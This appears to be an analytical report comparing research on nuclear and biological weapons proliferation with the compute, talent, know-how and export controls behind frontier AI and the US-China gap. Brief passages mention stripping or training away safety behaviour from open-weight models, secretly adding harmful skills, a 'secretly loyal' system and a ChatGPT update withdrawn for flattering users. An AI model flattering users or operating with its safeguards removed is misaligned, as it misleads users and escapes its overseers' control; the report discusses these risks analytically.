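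Miller's and Kroenig's findings conflict less than their papers' titles suggest. Both find that industrial capacity matters a great deal. Kroenig also tested foreign help with ordinary research and power reactors, and found that countries receiving it were, if anything, less likely to acquire weapons. A power reactor adds to a state's nuclear skills, as an enrichment plant does, but it gives the state more to lose by pursuing weapons.

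Miller's counts also provide base rates, meaning how often an event has happened among comparable cases. Fifteen programmes began in about 6,200 country-years, which is 0.24% per year or a little over 2% per decade for an average country. Of the 17 states that pursued the bomb after 1954, seven got it, or 41%. That 41% cannot be applied to every country, because most states with no hope of success never pursued the bomb.

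### Can the models forecast?

A regression can fit the past closely and still be useless for the future, because it can fit the accidents of a few cases. Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, tested 31 variables that earlier studies had called significant, and used three methods:

- Extreme bounds analysis reruns a regression with many different combinations of the other variables, to see whether a result survives.
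- Cross-validation fits a model to part of the data and scores its predictions on the rest.
- Random forests combine many decision trees, each of which splits the data by a series of questions, and so can pick up factors that matter only in combination.

Few of the 31 variables explained much about which states had sought or built the bomb, and even fewer improved predictions. There were nearly two proposed explanations for every state that had pursued the bomb since 1954, so it is unsurprising that many failed.

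Solingen and Malnight (2023) report in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies* that, in Bell's tests, the published models predicted little better than an extremely simple one, and no variable consistently explained or predicted proliferation. They add that a weak correlation does not prove that a factor has no influence. These tests count against Kroenig's confidence in capability, but they don't show that motive is the better predictor.

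Later work has concentrated on prediction. In *Predicting Proliferation* (2016), Kaplow and Gartzke built models to forecast cases that were not used to fit them. They looked for "triggers", the conditions under which a country is most likely to move from latent capability to a full weapons effort. Triggers are more useful to a forecaster than a list of countries that could build a bomb, since dozens could and few try.

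Kaplow (2024), in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*, found that the causes of proliferation have shifted over time, whereas most studies assume that the same factors mattered equally in 1945 and 2010. Kaplow fitted models to one span of years at a time, moved the span forward, and tested each model on other periods. There were good reasons to expect a shift, because nuclear technology has become easier to obtain since 1945 and the treaty system has grown up around it. A forecaster who uses the whole record is therefore relying partly on patterns that no longer hold, while one who uses only recent decades has even fewer cases.

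### Combining the two

Coles, Dalton and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, compared technical and social factors directly in *Utility of Social Modeling in Assessment of a State's Propensity for Nuclear Proliferation* (2011). They built a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked factors with probabilities attached to each link. Experts at the laboratory supplied the probabilities. Nuclear technology, fissile material and economic capacity fed into capability, and factors such as regional stability and diplomatic isolation fed into motivation. Treaty commitments counted as barriers. For each country and year, the network gave a probability for each of five levels of risk, from very low to very high.

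The researchers compared these results with Singh and Way's record of which states were uninterested, exploring, pursuing or acquiring. They translated each category into probabilities over the same five levels and measured how far each model's probabilities were from them, on a scale from zero (a perfect match) to about 1.41 (the worst possible score). The full model's average distance was 0.73, compared with 0.83 for technical factors alone and 0.86 for social factors alone. The full model was closer to the record than the technical-only model 59% of the time.

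This supports using both kinds of evidence, but 0.73 is a poor score. Most countries have never shown any interest in the bomb, so rating every country "very low" every year would have been almost exactly right for most of the data. Even if a fifth of the country-years were exceptions and this forecast got the worst possible score on all of them, it would average about 0.3. The experts who supplied the probabilities also knew how history had turned out. Coles and colleagues acknowledge that translating Singh and Way's categories differently changes the results.

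### Few cases, crude proxies and mixed causes

These studies use thousands of country-years, but consecutive years for the same country add little information. Sweden in 1958, for example, was much the same as Sweden in 1957. The effective sample is the few states that tried to get the bomb, so one disputed case can change an answer. Miller found that 4 of the 9 with energy programmes succeeded (44%), against 3 of the 8 without (38%). North Korea is hard to classify because builders worked on a power reactor there only briefly. Counting it as a state with an energy programme changes the figures to 50% and 29%, which widens the gap from 7 percentage points to 21.

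The proxies for motive are cruder than those for capability. France and Belgium were both American allies, so a yes-or-no variable for alliances gives them the same value, although McNamara's officials could see in 1963 that France badly wanted the bomb and Belgium did not. Bell suggests that threats affect nuclear decisions only as leaders perceive them, and a list of rivals doesn't include those perceptions. Trade figures are also a crude sign of political direction. Solingen and Malnight point out that South Korea's president chose an outward-looking economic strategy in 1964, when the country still traded very little.

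Random error in a measure usually makes its estimated effect look smaller than it is. A regression that compares well-measured capability with badly measured motive therefore favours capability, even if the two matter equally. This is probably the main reason regressions give motive less weight than the histories of Japan, Sweden and Canada suggest.

Some proxies may also reflect a motive rather than shape it. Kroenig found that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons. But as CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains, countries with no interest in the bomb join the treaty readily. Membership may therefore help forecasters predict which countries will seek the bomb, even if joining did not change any country's intentions.

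Capability has a similar problem, because governments that want a bomb train nuclear engineers and explosives specialists. Motive may therefore explain part of the link that Jo and Gartzke found between latent capability and nuclear weapons. Coles and colleagues looked for this by measuring the correlation between motivation and nuclear technology within each country, and checking whether it grew stronger with a delay of up to five years. The correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.74 in India but fell from 0.77 to 0.62 in Iraq, and they found no general pattern.

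Miller tried to reduce the problem by using each year's reactors to predict weapons decisions one year later. A one-year delay is too short for a country like Sweden, which designed its energy programme with a bomb in mind more than a decade before it decided against building one.

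## Why do determined and well-funded weapons programmes fail?

A government can hire scientists and buy machinery and still fail to build a weapon. Much of the necessary skill exists only in people who have already done the work, and bad management can stop a new team from learning it. Counting a country's metallurgists, as Jo and Gartzke did, reveals little about whether its weapons team has this skill or is well managed.

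### Skill that instructions leave out

Explicit knowledge is what people can write down, such as a formula or a blueprint, and then copy and send anywhere. Tacit knowledge is the rest, such as how to ride a bicycle. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) draws on the history of weapons programmes and the recollections of designers to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to developing nuclear weapons.

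The physicists who built the first atomic bombs expected the design to be simple once they had enough uranium or plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because the design work would be too simple. The laboratory eventually employed thousands of people, many of them on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

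If the skill depends on people, a country can lose it. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if all design work stopped and the last designers retired without training successors, the world would, in a qualified sense, have "uninvented" nuclear weapons. Anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the technology, although they would still have the old documents and know that a bomb can work. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one way to make disarmament harder to reverse. No nuclear-armed state has stopped for a generation and then started again, so nobody has yet seen uninvention happen.

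### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ran the Nth Country Experiment, named for whichever country might build a bomb next. It tested whether a few capable physicists with no weapons experience could produce a credible design from unclassified literature alone. The result seems to contradict MacKenzie and Spinardi.

*Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) describes how the experiment worked. Two young physicists on one-year appointments, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, began working half-time in May 1964, and Robert Selden, an army researcher, joined them in March 1965. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory kept the team away from its weapons designers. It required all technical questions and answers to be in writing because it worried that colleagues might give something away through "raised eyebrows or surprised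 expressions", according to a declassified laboratory account.

The team finished its design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work over two and a half years. The designers thought their device would work without a test. They later learned that it would have been about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, according to interviews summarised by the National Security Archive.

The Nth Country Experiment is good evidence that a small team can recreate a basic bomb design without help from anyone who has made one. But its three physicists had advantages that the first designers lacked. They knew a bomb was possible, and they had twenty years of published work on reactors, explosives and nuclear physics. They could also ask for calculations and experimental results from senior laboratory staff, who acted as the imaginary country's support teams. A real Nth country would have to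 find and train its own support teams.

The Nth Country team also built nothing. *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), a post on a nuclear history blog, points out that designing a bomb on paper is trivial compared with producing the nuclear material and safely making and assembling the parts. Two Livermore physicists critiqued the design, but according to the Nuclear Museum, censors removed so much of the critique that its objections are unclear. The experiment doesn't refute MacKenzie and Spinardi, because much of the tacit knowledge in a weapons programme is about how to make things.

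Even this small paper exercise had organisational problems. At first the designers worked separately and duplicated each other's efforts. They put off some requests for help because they did not want to look foolish. In the autumn of 1965 they thought they could finish within a month or two, but they took about another year. Frank thought they would have benefited from explaining and defending their ideas to colleagues with different training.

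### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had a strong motive, plenty of money and trained scientists, but most of its weapons work still failed. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached a coming apocalypse. In March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground. The attack eventually killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Jean Pascal Zanders, a specialist in chemical and biological warfare.

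The cult Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia. Estimates of its wealth range from hundreds of millions of dollars to more than a billion. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had done graduate research on viruses, and Masami Tsuchiya, who led the chemical work, had a master's degree in organic chemistry. The cult spent six years and about $10 million trying to make weapons from anthrax and botulinum toxin. It failed at every stage, according to a book by the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons* excerpts.

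Determined and well-funded weapons programmes can fail because they lack the right skills. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) reconstructs the cult's programmes, drawing on interviews with members, some of them on death row. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas properly trained chemists can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The cult's Endo was a qualified scientist, but his training with viruses did not give him that feel for bacteria.

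The cult's organisation and secrecy made this worse. Asahara and a small inner circle chose the projects and gave them to trusted followers, so no independent expert could tell them that the work was going badly. The cult could not advertise for an experienced bacteriologist or ask outsiders what it was doing wrong. It was also impatient. When its scientists failed with one agent, they moved to another and lost much of what they had learned. The sarin used in Tokyo was impure because the cult expected police raids and made it in a hurry, and this reduced the death toll.

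The cult's two programmes had the same leader, funds, secrecy and impatience, but only the chemical one killed anyone. Bad organisation alone therefore can't explain why the biological programme failed, and some of the difference must come from the technology. Even the chemical programme fell far short of its aims, because the large sarin plant the cult built never worked as planned.

Aum is only one case, and NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* notes that there are few such cases to learn from. But Aum does show that failure with one technology does not reliably predict failure with another. An analyst who learned in 1993 that the cult had tried and failed to spread anthrax might reasonably have dismissed it as incompetent, two years before its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway.

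### Biological weapons programmes run by states

States with far more money than Aum have had similar trouble. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argued that a biological programme's success depends on how its managers organise the work and on the social setting, as well as on information and expertise. Her later book of the same name, based partly on interviews with former weapons scientists, gives figures for the main cases.

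| Programme | Duration | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 60 years | $35 billion | Several traditional agents in bombs, but engineered germs stayed exploratory |
| United States | 27 years | $700 million | A small arsenal of bombs, and no missiles to deliver the agents |
| Iraq | 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five | Ineffective bombs |
| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | Poisons for assassinations only |
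| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years | About $10 million | Failure at every stage |

Living organisms change and respond to how people handle them, so a method that works in one laboratory may fail in another, or in the same one at a larger scale. Teams learn to handle this by trial and error. Much of what they learn is what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls communal knowledge, which a team has together but no single member has in full, so a government that recruits one expert gets only part of it. The skill also fades without practice, and experience with one organism may not carry over to another.

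Secrecy especially harms this kind of learning. Scientists solve problems by talking to each other, but a secret programme separates its teams and limits what each one knows. A government therefore struggles to hide its programme while letting its scientists learn quickly.

The Soviet and American programmes had different faults, according to the book's account as summarised in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016). Soviet scientists worked under rigid plans, shortages, political interference and secrecy, so they concentrated on following correct procedures and sometimes faked results. The American programme suffered from poor coordination and repeated reorganisations, and its leaders generally gave it low priority.

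That low priority complicates the argument. The small American arsenal may partly reflect the government's weak motive to build biological weapons, so it is weaker evidence that they are hard to make. The Soviet record also limits the thesis. Eden and colleagues quote a newspaper report that the Soviet programme, despite its inefficiency, produced hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of smallpox and plague. The programme was disappointing compared with what $35 billion might have bought, but it was still dangerous. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence is most convincing for small, secret programmes with limited budgets.

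### When leaders get in the way

Nuclear programmes have also become less successful, even though the basic science is now widely known. Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* counts seventeen states that decided to pursue nuclear weapons, mostly using Singh and Way's dates. All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded. Of the ten that began between 1970 and 2010, only three succeeded (South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea), and Iran's was unresolved when Hymans wrote. The successful projects took about seven years on average if they began before 1970 and about seventeen if they began later.

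Later nuclear weapons projects were not quicker than the first ones, which suggests that technical difficulty is not the main obstacle. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain built their bombs when nuclear energy was a new field, while most later states had run at least a research reactor for years before they began. Hymans blames political leaders. He argues that scientists do careful, cooperative work when leaders respect their professional judgment, but that where state institutions are weak, a ruler can override the experts and so undermine the project he wants to speed up.

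Libya and Iraq fit this account well, but some of the failures in the count had other causes. Hymans counts a project as unsuccessful if the state abandoned it for any reason. Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, the 1991 Gulf War ended Iraq's project, and South Korea gave up under American pressure. The scientists in these three cases might have succeeded with more time. Without these cases and Iran, three of the six later projects succeeded, which is still much worse than the earlier seven in seven. The early group also included all five great powers that now hold permanent seats on the UN Security Council.

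The average of seventeen years comes from only three projects, which took 5, 18 and 29 years. South Africa was faster than Britain. Hymans also considered whether treaties, alliances, military threats, wealth or weaker ambition could explain the decline, and concluded that each helps explain it but none is enough. The evidence supports only the conclusion that management has been one important cause of failure among several.

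The main lesson for forecasters is that actors who try to build a weapon have succeeded much less often in recent decades than the spread of technology would suggest. Of the nine later projects with a known outcome, three succeeded.

### The case that motive is the real limit

Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied the history of the gas centrifuge in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). He argued that nearly every state could build the basic 1960s type without foreign help. He concluded that export controls and secrecy can't prevent proliferation for long, and that governments should pay more attention to why states want the bomb.

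The wartime American uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge employed about 12,000 people at its peak. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp as writing that by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. Kemp thought such a plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014, which would cover enriching the uranium but not building the weapon.

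Many countries have succeeded in building centrifuges. Kemp examined about twenty centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations. Fourteen countries succeeded with "only a minimum of technical and human resources", according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), while Jenkins, a former British diplomat, puts the number that succeeded without outside help at thirteen. Most of the countries with centrifuges did not go on to build weapons. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp said that states such as Italy and Sweden seem to have been satisfied with being able to build a weapon if they ever needed one.

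Kemp concedes in the same interview that a state must still know how to run a research programme, and that Libya and possibly Iraq did not. Kemp expects this lack of knowledge to stop only a small subset of future proliferators.

Kemp and Hymans study different groups of countries, so they disagree less than they appear to. Most of the states in Kemp's argument had competent institutions, and many of them never tried to build a bomb. Hymans studied only states that did try, and by the 1970s these included several with erratic rulers or weak institutions. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, cites research suggesting that personalist regimes, where power belongs to one ruler, pursue nuclear weapons more often than others but succeed less often. The states most willing to try were therefore often the least capable. Kemp is right that motive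 was the limit for Sweden, but Libya was limited by capability.

### Which know-how is hard to move

Pakistan's centrifuge programme suggests that copying a complicated design can take longer than inventing a simple one. The Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan stole plans from Urenco, a European enrichment company. According to Montgomery, Urenco had already abandoned the design, and the plans were incomplete and did not explain the designers' choices. Pakistan dropped its own simpler approach to follow them. Kemp estimated that the resulting design took six years to complete, while simple home-grown designs took an average of two.

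Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran and Libya, which ran into the same problems. Montgomery argues that the network slowed proliferation overall, partly because buying the same parts made the programmes easier to detect. Kroenig found that foreign help makes a bomb more likely, but that help is much less useful when the seller provides equipment and drawings without experienced people.

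Tacit knowledge matters in Kemp's cases too, but engineers can often develop it themselves if the machine is simple and their country's ordinary industry already has most of the skills. Outside knowledge still saves time. A 1964 American study, released through the National Security Archive, estimated that one group of countries would need eight years to build a centrifuge plant, or five with some technical knowledge of American work.

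Learning is much harder when engineers can't tell what went wrong. A metal part behaves much the same way each time, so they can test it, change it and test it again. But a failure in a bacterial culture may come from the organism, the equipment or the person handling it. Montgomery adds that in any complex technology mistakes are easy to make and hard to diagnose. This slows trial and error and makes someone who has seen the same fault before very valuable.

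Know-how is also harder to move when it is spread across many specialists. Three physicists could design a bomb on paper, but producing and assembling one takes a large organisation. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's article in a CIA journal, lists institutions able to manage a large construction project among the things a state needs besides the will to build a bomb. A ruler can't import such an institution along with the equipment, and can easily wreck one by interfering.

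These barriers can fall. Kemp points out that the technologies needed for nuclear weapons have hardly changed while states' skills have grown for half a century, so what was once specialist knowledge may now be ordinary engineering. The same could happen in biology. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that automated equipment still needs skilled users, because machines rarely automate a whole task and people must notice and correct the machines' errors. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons* otherwise praises the book but casts doubt on whether the barriers will survive future progress in biotechnology. Eden raises the same question about CRISPR, a gene-editing method that appeared as the book was nearing completion, and suggests studying which tasks still require tacit knowledge and how often users make mistakes.

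## What does an actor need to build frontier AI, and who has it?

Building frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at a given time, takes compute, talent, tacit knowledge and a user base. These are easier to acquire than the resources of a weapons programme, because an actor can rent compute, hire a rival's staff and copy a finished model, whereas nobody can copy a finished bomb. How much an actor needs depends on what it wants to do. A company trying to build the world's most powerful system has to keep up with its rivals on nearly everything, while a criminal gang needs very little to strip the safeguards from someone else's model.

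### Compute

Training sets a model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine what it does. Developers train a model by running huge quantities of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. They need the same kind of chips for experiments beforehand and for serving users afterwards, so an actor with more compute can train larger models, try more ideas and sell to more customers. Parrack (*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) argues that compute will matter even more as AI takes over research work, because developers will be able to run more AI researchers on spare chips.

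Developers rarely publish what a training run costs. Some of the best public estimates come from Ben Cottier, Robi Rahman and colleagues, in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024). They put the chips and energy for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about $40 million, and found that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If that trend has held, the largest run of late 2026 costs a little under $1 billion. The $40 million covers only the share of the chips' working life that the run used. Buying the chips would have cost about $800 million, so a newcomer that can't rent chips needs far more money than the cost of a run.

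Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of an H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The estimates cover chips from five makers, and Epoch AI acknowledges that they miss some owners.

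OpenAI and Anthropic, which build two of the strongest families of models, mostly rent their compute. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Epoch AI traces OpenAI's compute mainly to Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic's to Google and Amazon. Renting lets a young company reach the frontier without building data centres, but the company it rents from may also be a competitor. Epoch AI notes that the leading developers use only part of the world's compute. Much of the rest is latent capability, since its owners could use it for frontier training if they chose to.

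An actor has to keep buying chips to hold its share of the world's AI computing capacity, whereas Japan's plutonium will be as useful for a bomb next year as it is now. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, an actor that stopped buying would see its share fall by more than two-thirds in a year.

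Few actors can afford to keep up with the leading AI companies. The biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on data centres in 2026, roughly 2% of US economic output, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026). Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

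### The American lead and the chip controls

Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's count of customs records and Chinese production. The American share reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models.

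Estimates of the compute gap between the United States and China vary because they measure different things. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the compute in leading AI chips at the end of 2025, compared with the 10% located in China. Parrack gives the United States a nine-to-one advantage, and Dan Wang's essay *America and China*, published by Freedom Frequency, puts it at about seven to one. Neither ownership nor location shows how much compute Chinese developers can use, because they can also rent foreign-owned chips in other countries, such as Malaysia.

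Smuggling makes the estimates even less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle figure, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute.

China's own chips do not come close to filling the gap. Huawei, its leading AI chip designer, will produce about 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), because its chips are weaker and it makes fewer of them. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has a lower estimate for 2026, about 1–2% of American production, as David Feith of the Hudson Institute reports. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

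American export controls are a large part of the reason. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and has alternately tightened and loosened its policy since. In January 2026 it began reviewing licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. According to the Institute for Progress, Nvidia had produced about 250,000 new H200s by early March, then reportedly stopped because it was waiting for Beijing to approve the imports, so China's own government was also limiting the country's supply.

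The controls had a large gap because they covered the sale of chips but not their rental. Since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world, and BIS repeated this in guidance in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But a Chinese developer could legally use chips that somebody else owned in a third country. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that American officials began mapping this rental trade in the summer, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a strong model called Kimi K3.

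A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closes much of the gap. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

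The threshold for "significant" is low. BIS set it at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips of similar processing power, nearly three times as many. BIS counts linked sites together, so operators can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between them. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, so estimates made in late 2026 don't reflect the rule's full effect.

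Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, projects how American policy could change the gap. It measures the gap as the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute that Chinese firms can use, including what they rent.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows strongly | 2030, if it grows weakly |
|---|---|---|---|
| China may rent through American cloud companies | 7 | 3 | 5 |
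| Strict limits on rental, smuggling and H200 sales | 12 | 5 | 17 |

In the near term, the choice of policy matters most. By 2030, the result depends at least as much on how much Chinese factories produce. Strict controls with strong Chinese production would leave the same gap as loose controls with weak production.

### Talent

Researchers and engineers choose a model's design, prepare its data, keep the training run going and decide which experiments should use the available chips. They are also expensive. Staff pay, including company shares, made up between 29% and 49% of the development cost of the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail.

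Top AI researchers are harder to count than chips, and analysts mostly rely on conference papers. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, tracked the researchers who wrote the top-rated fifth of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In 2019, 59% of them worked in the United States and 11% in China. By 2022, the figures were 42% and 28%. Nearly half of the 2022 group had earned their first degree in China, so many had moved abroad. The United States kept a larger lead among the top 2%, with 57% to China's 12%.

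These figures are old, and a conference paper is weak evidence that someone can build a frontier model, especially now that leading companies publish less about how they build theirs. More recent paper counts are also weak evidence. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026), summarising Stanford University's AI Index, gives China 41% of the top papers, but the United States still produced more notable models, 50 to China's 30.

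Researchers still move towards money and compute. According to Freedom Frequency's essay, American laboratories attract many researchers from China because of higher salaries, more chips and talented colleagues. But China doesn't depend on getting them back. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution looked at about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work.

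DeepSeek's papers also show that a strong team can be small. Many governments and companies could hire two hundred good people if they paid competitive salaries and offered researchers enough chips to make the job attractive. For those that can do both, talent is less of a barrier than compute. A government with money but little compute will struggle to hire researchers as well. AI assistance may also reduce the number of people an actor needs.

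### Know-how in training

Large training runs go wrong in ways that published descriptions do not prepare people for. In 2022 Meta's researchers published a paper and a logbook about OPT-175B, a model trained on almost a thousand chips. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months. Sometimes training became unstable, and the team had to go back to an earlier saved version and adjust the settings. The logbook presumably attracted so much interest because few people outside the big companies had seen such problems.

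Even a company with experience and plenty of chips can struggle to build a better model. Meta is one of the five largest owners of AI compute, yet in 2025 it postponed the release of Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest model, after engineers reportedly struggled to improve it enough. Meta then reorganised its AI work and offered very large pay packages to researchers from rival firms. This is only one case, and outsiders do not know exactly what went wrong, but a lack of compute is unlikely to have been the cause.

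The cost of experiments also shows how much know-how is worth. DeepSeek reported that V3's final training run used about $5.6 million of chip time, not counting all the earlier research and trials. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with only a minority going to the final runs of models it released. Most of the money therefore went to finding out what works, and a follower who already knows can skip a good deal of this spending.

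Developers behind the frontier often learn the leaders' methods quickly. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, without explaining how it had trained it. Four months later, DeepSeek matched much of o1's performance and published its own method. Within days, a group at the University of California, Berkeley had reproduced the basic effect in a small model for about $30. DeepSeek later developed a way to reduce the computation a model needs for long texts. Other Chinese laboratories, such as Z.ai, had adopted it by April 2026, according to the analyst Kyle Chan's testimony to Congress that month.

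Know-how in AI therefore spreads faster than the know-how whose absence stopped Aum Shinrikyo's biologists. Code behaves much the same on different clusters, and a small experiment may give a result within hours, so researchers can usually tell whether they copied a method correctly. Judgment about large training runs is the hardest part to copy, because few people get to practise and a mistake can waste months and a great deal of money.

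Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets an actor skip much of the learning needed to build a strong model. Chinese developers have used the outputs of American models this way, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an investor's newsletter. American companies are now trying to stop them. Distillation requires continued access to a stronger model, so it helps an actor catch up but is of little use for taking the lead.

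The other shortcut is to download an open-weight model. Its parameters already contain the results of its developer's experiments, so the user doesn't need to know how to train it. Centrifuge plans were much less useful to Pakistan, because its engineers still had to build the machine. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that people who download such a model can turn off outside monitoring, train away its safety behaviour and secretly add harmful skills, and that the developer cannot recall it.

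### What a user base adds

Of the revenue, feedback data and reach that come with a large user base, only revenue clearly helps an actor build a stronger model.

Epoch AI found that rapid growth in revenue and funding has let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their compute faster than the world's total has grown. Within a few years, they may use so much of the world's compute that they can grow only as fast as the supply of chips. The six leading Chinese firms have about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by Epoch AI's estimate. But the money doesn't have to come from AI customers. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of advertising, and a government can pay out of taxes, so an actor without users can still reach the frontier if somebody is willing to fund it for years.

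Human feedback is useful for training models, but it is much less certain that having many users gives a company an important advantage. In 2022, Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI showed that people preferred the answers of a small model trained on human ratings to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. But the ratings came from about 40 contractors, and any well-funded actor could hire that many. Ratings from ordinary users can also make a model worse. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users excessively, and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users do provide realistic examples of what people want from a model that contractors may not think of, but no public evidence shows that this gives the largest companies a decisive advantage.

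A model's reach adds little to its ability but has a large effect on how much it can change the world. A developer can gain reach without owning the chips. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes how American-built infrastructure helps Chinese models spread. When other companies host an open-weight model, its developer gains influence but usually receives little of the revenue and none of the usage data. Reach matters most to an actor who wants to build a secretly loyal system.

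### How far the followers are behind

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI measures the lag as the time between the first leading model reaching a given score and the first follower matching it. Since 2023 every model at the frontier of the index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This lag is probably shorter because it covers only recent models, while the Chinese average goes back to 2023. The gap between open and closed models had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

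Other measures make the gap look smaller. Caixin Global reported that Stanford's AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% and called it near parity. But a small difference in score can represent months of work. On Epoch's index, where OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scores about 152, the four-month lag of open-weight models is only 8 points.

The results for Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, depend on who chose the tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked K3 third, behind those two models.

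By November, most published estimates of China's lag were longer. Freedom Frequency's essay gives six to nine months. Parekh expects the gap to grow from between three and six months to nine, now that the United States is acting against smuggling, rental and distillation at once. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as its upper figure. These longer estimates are partly forecasts, because the new chip rule has had little time to work.

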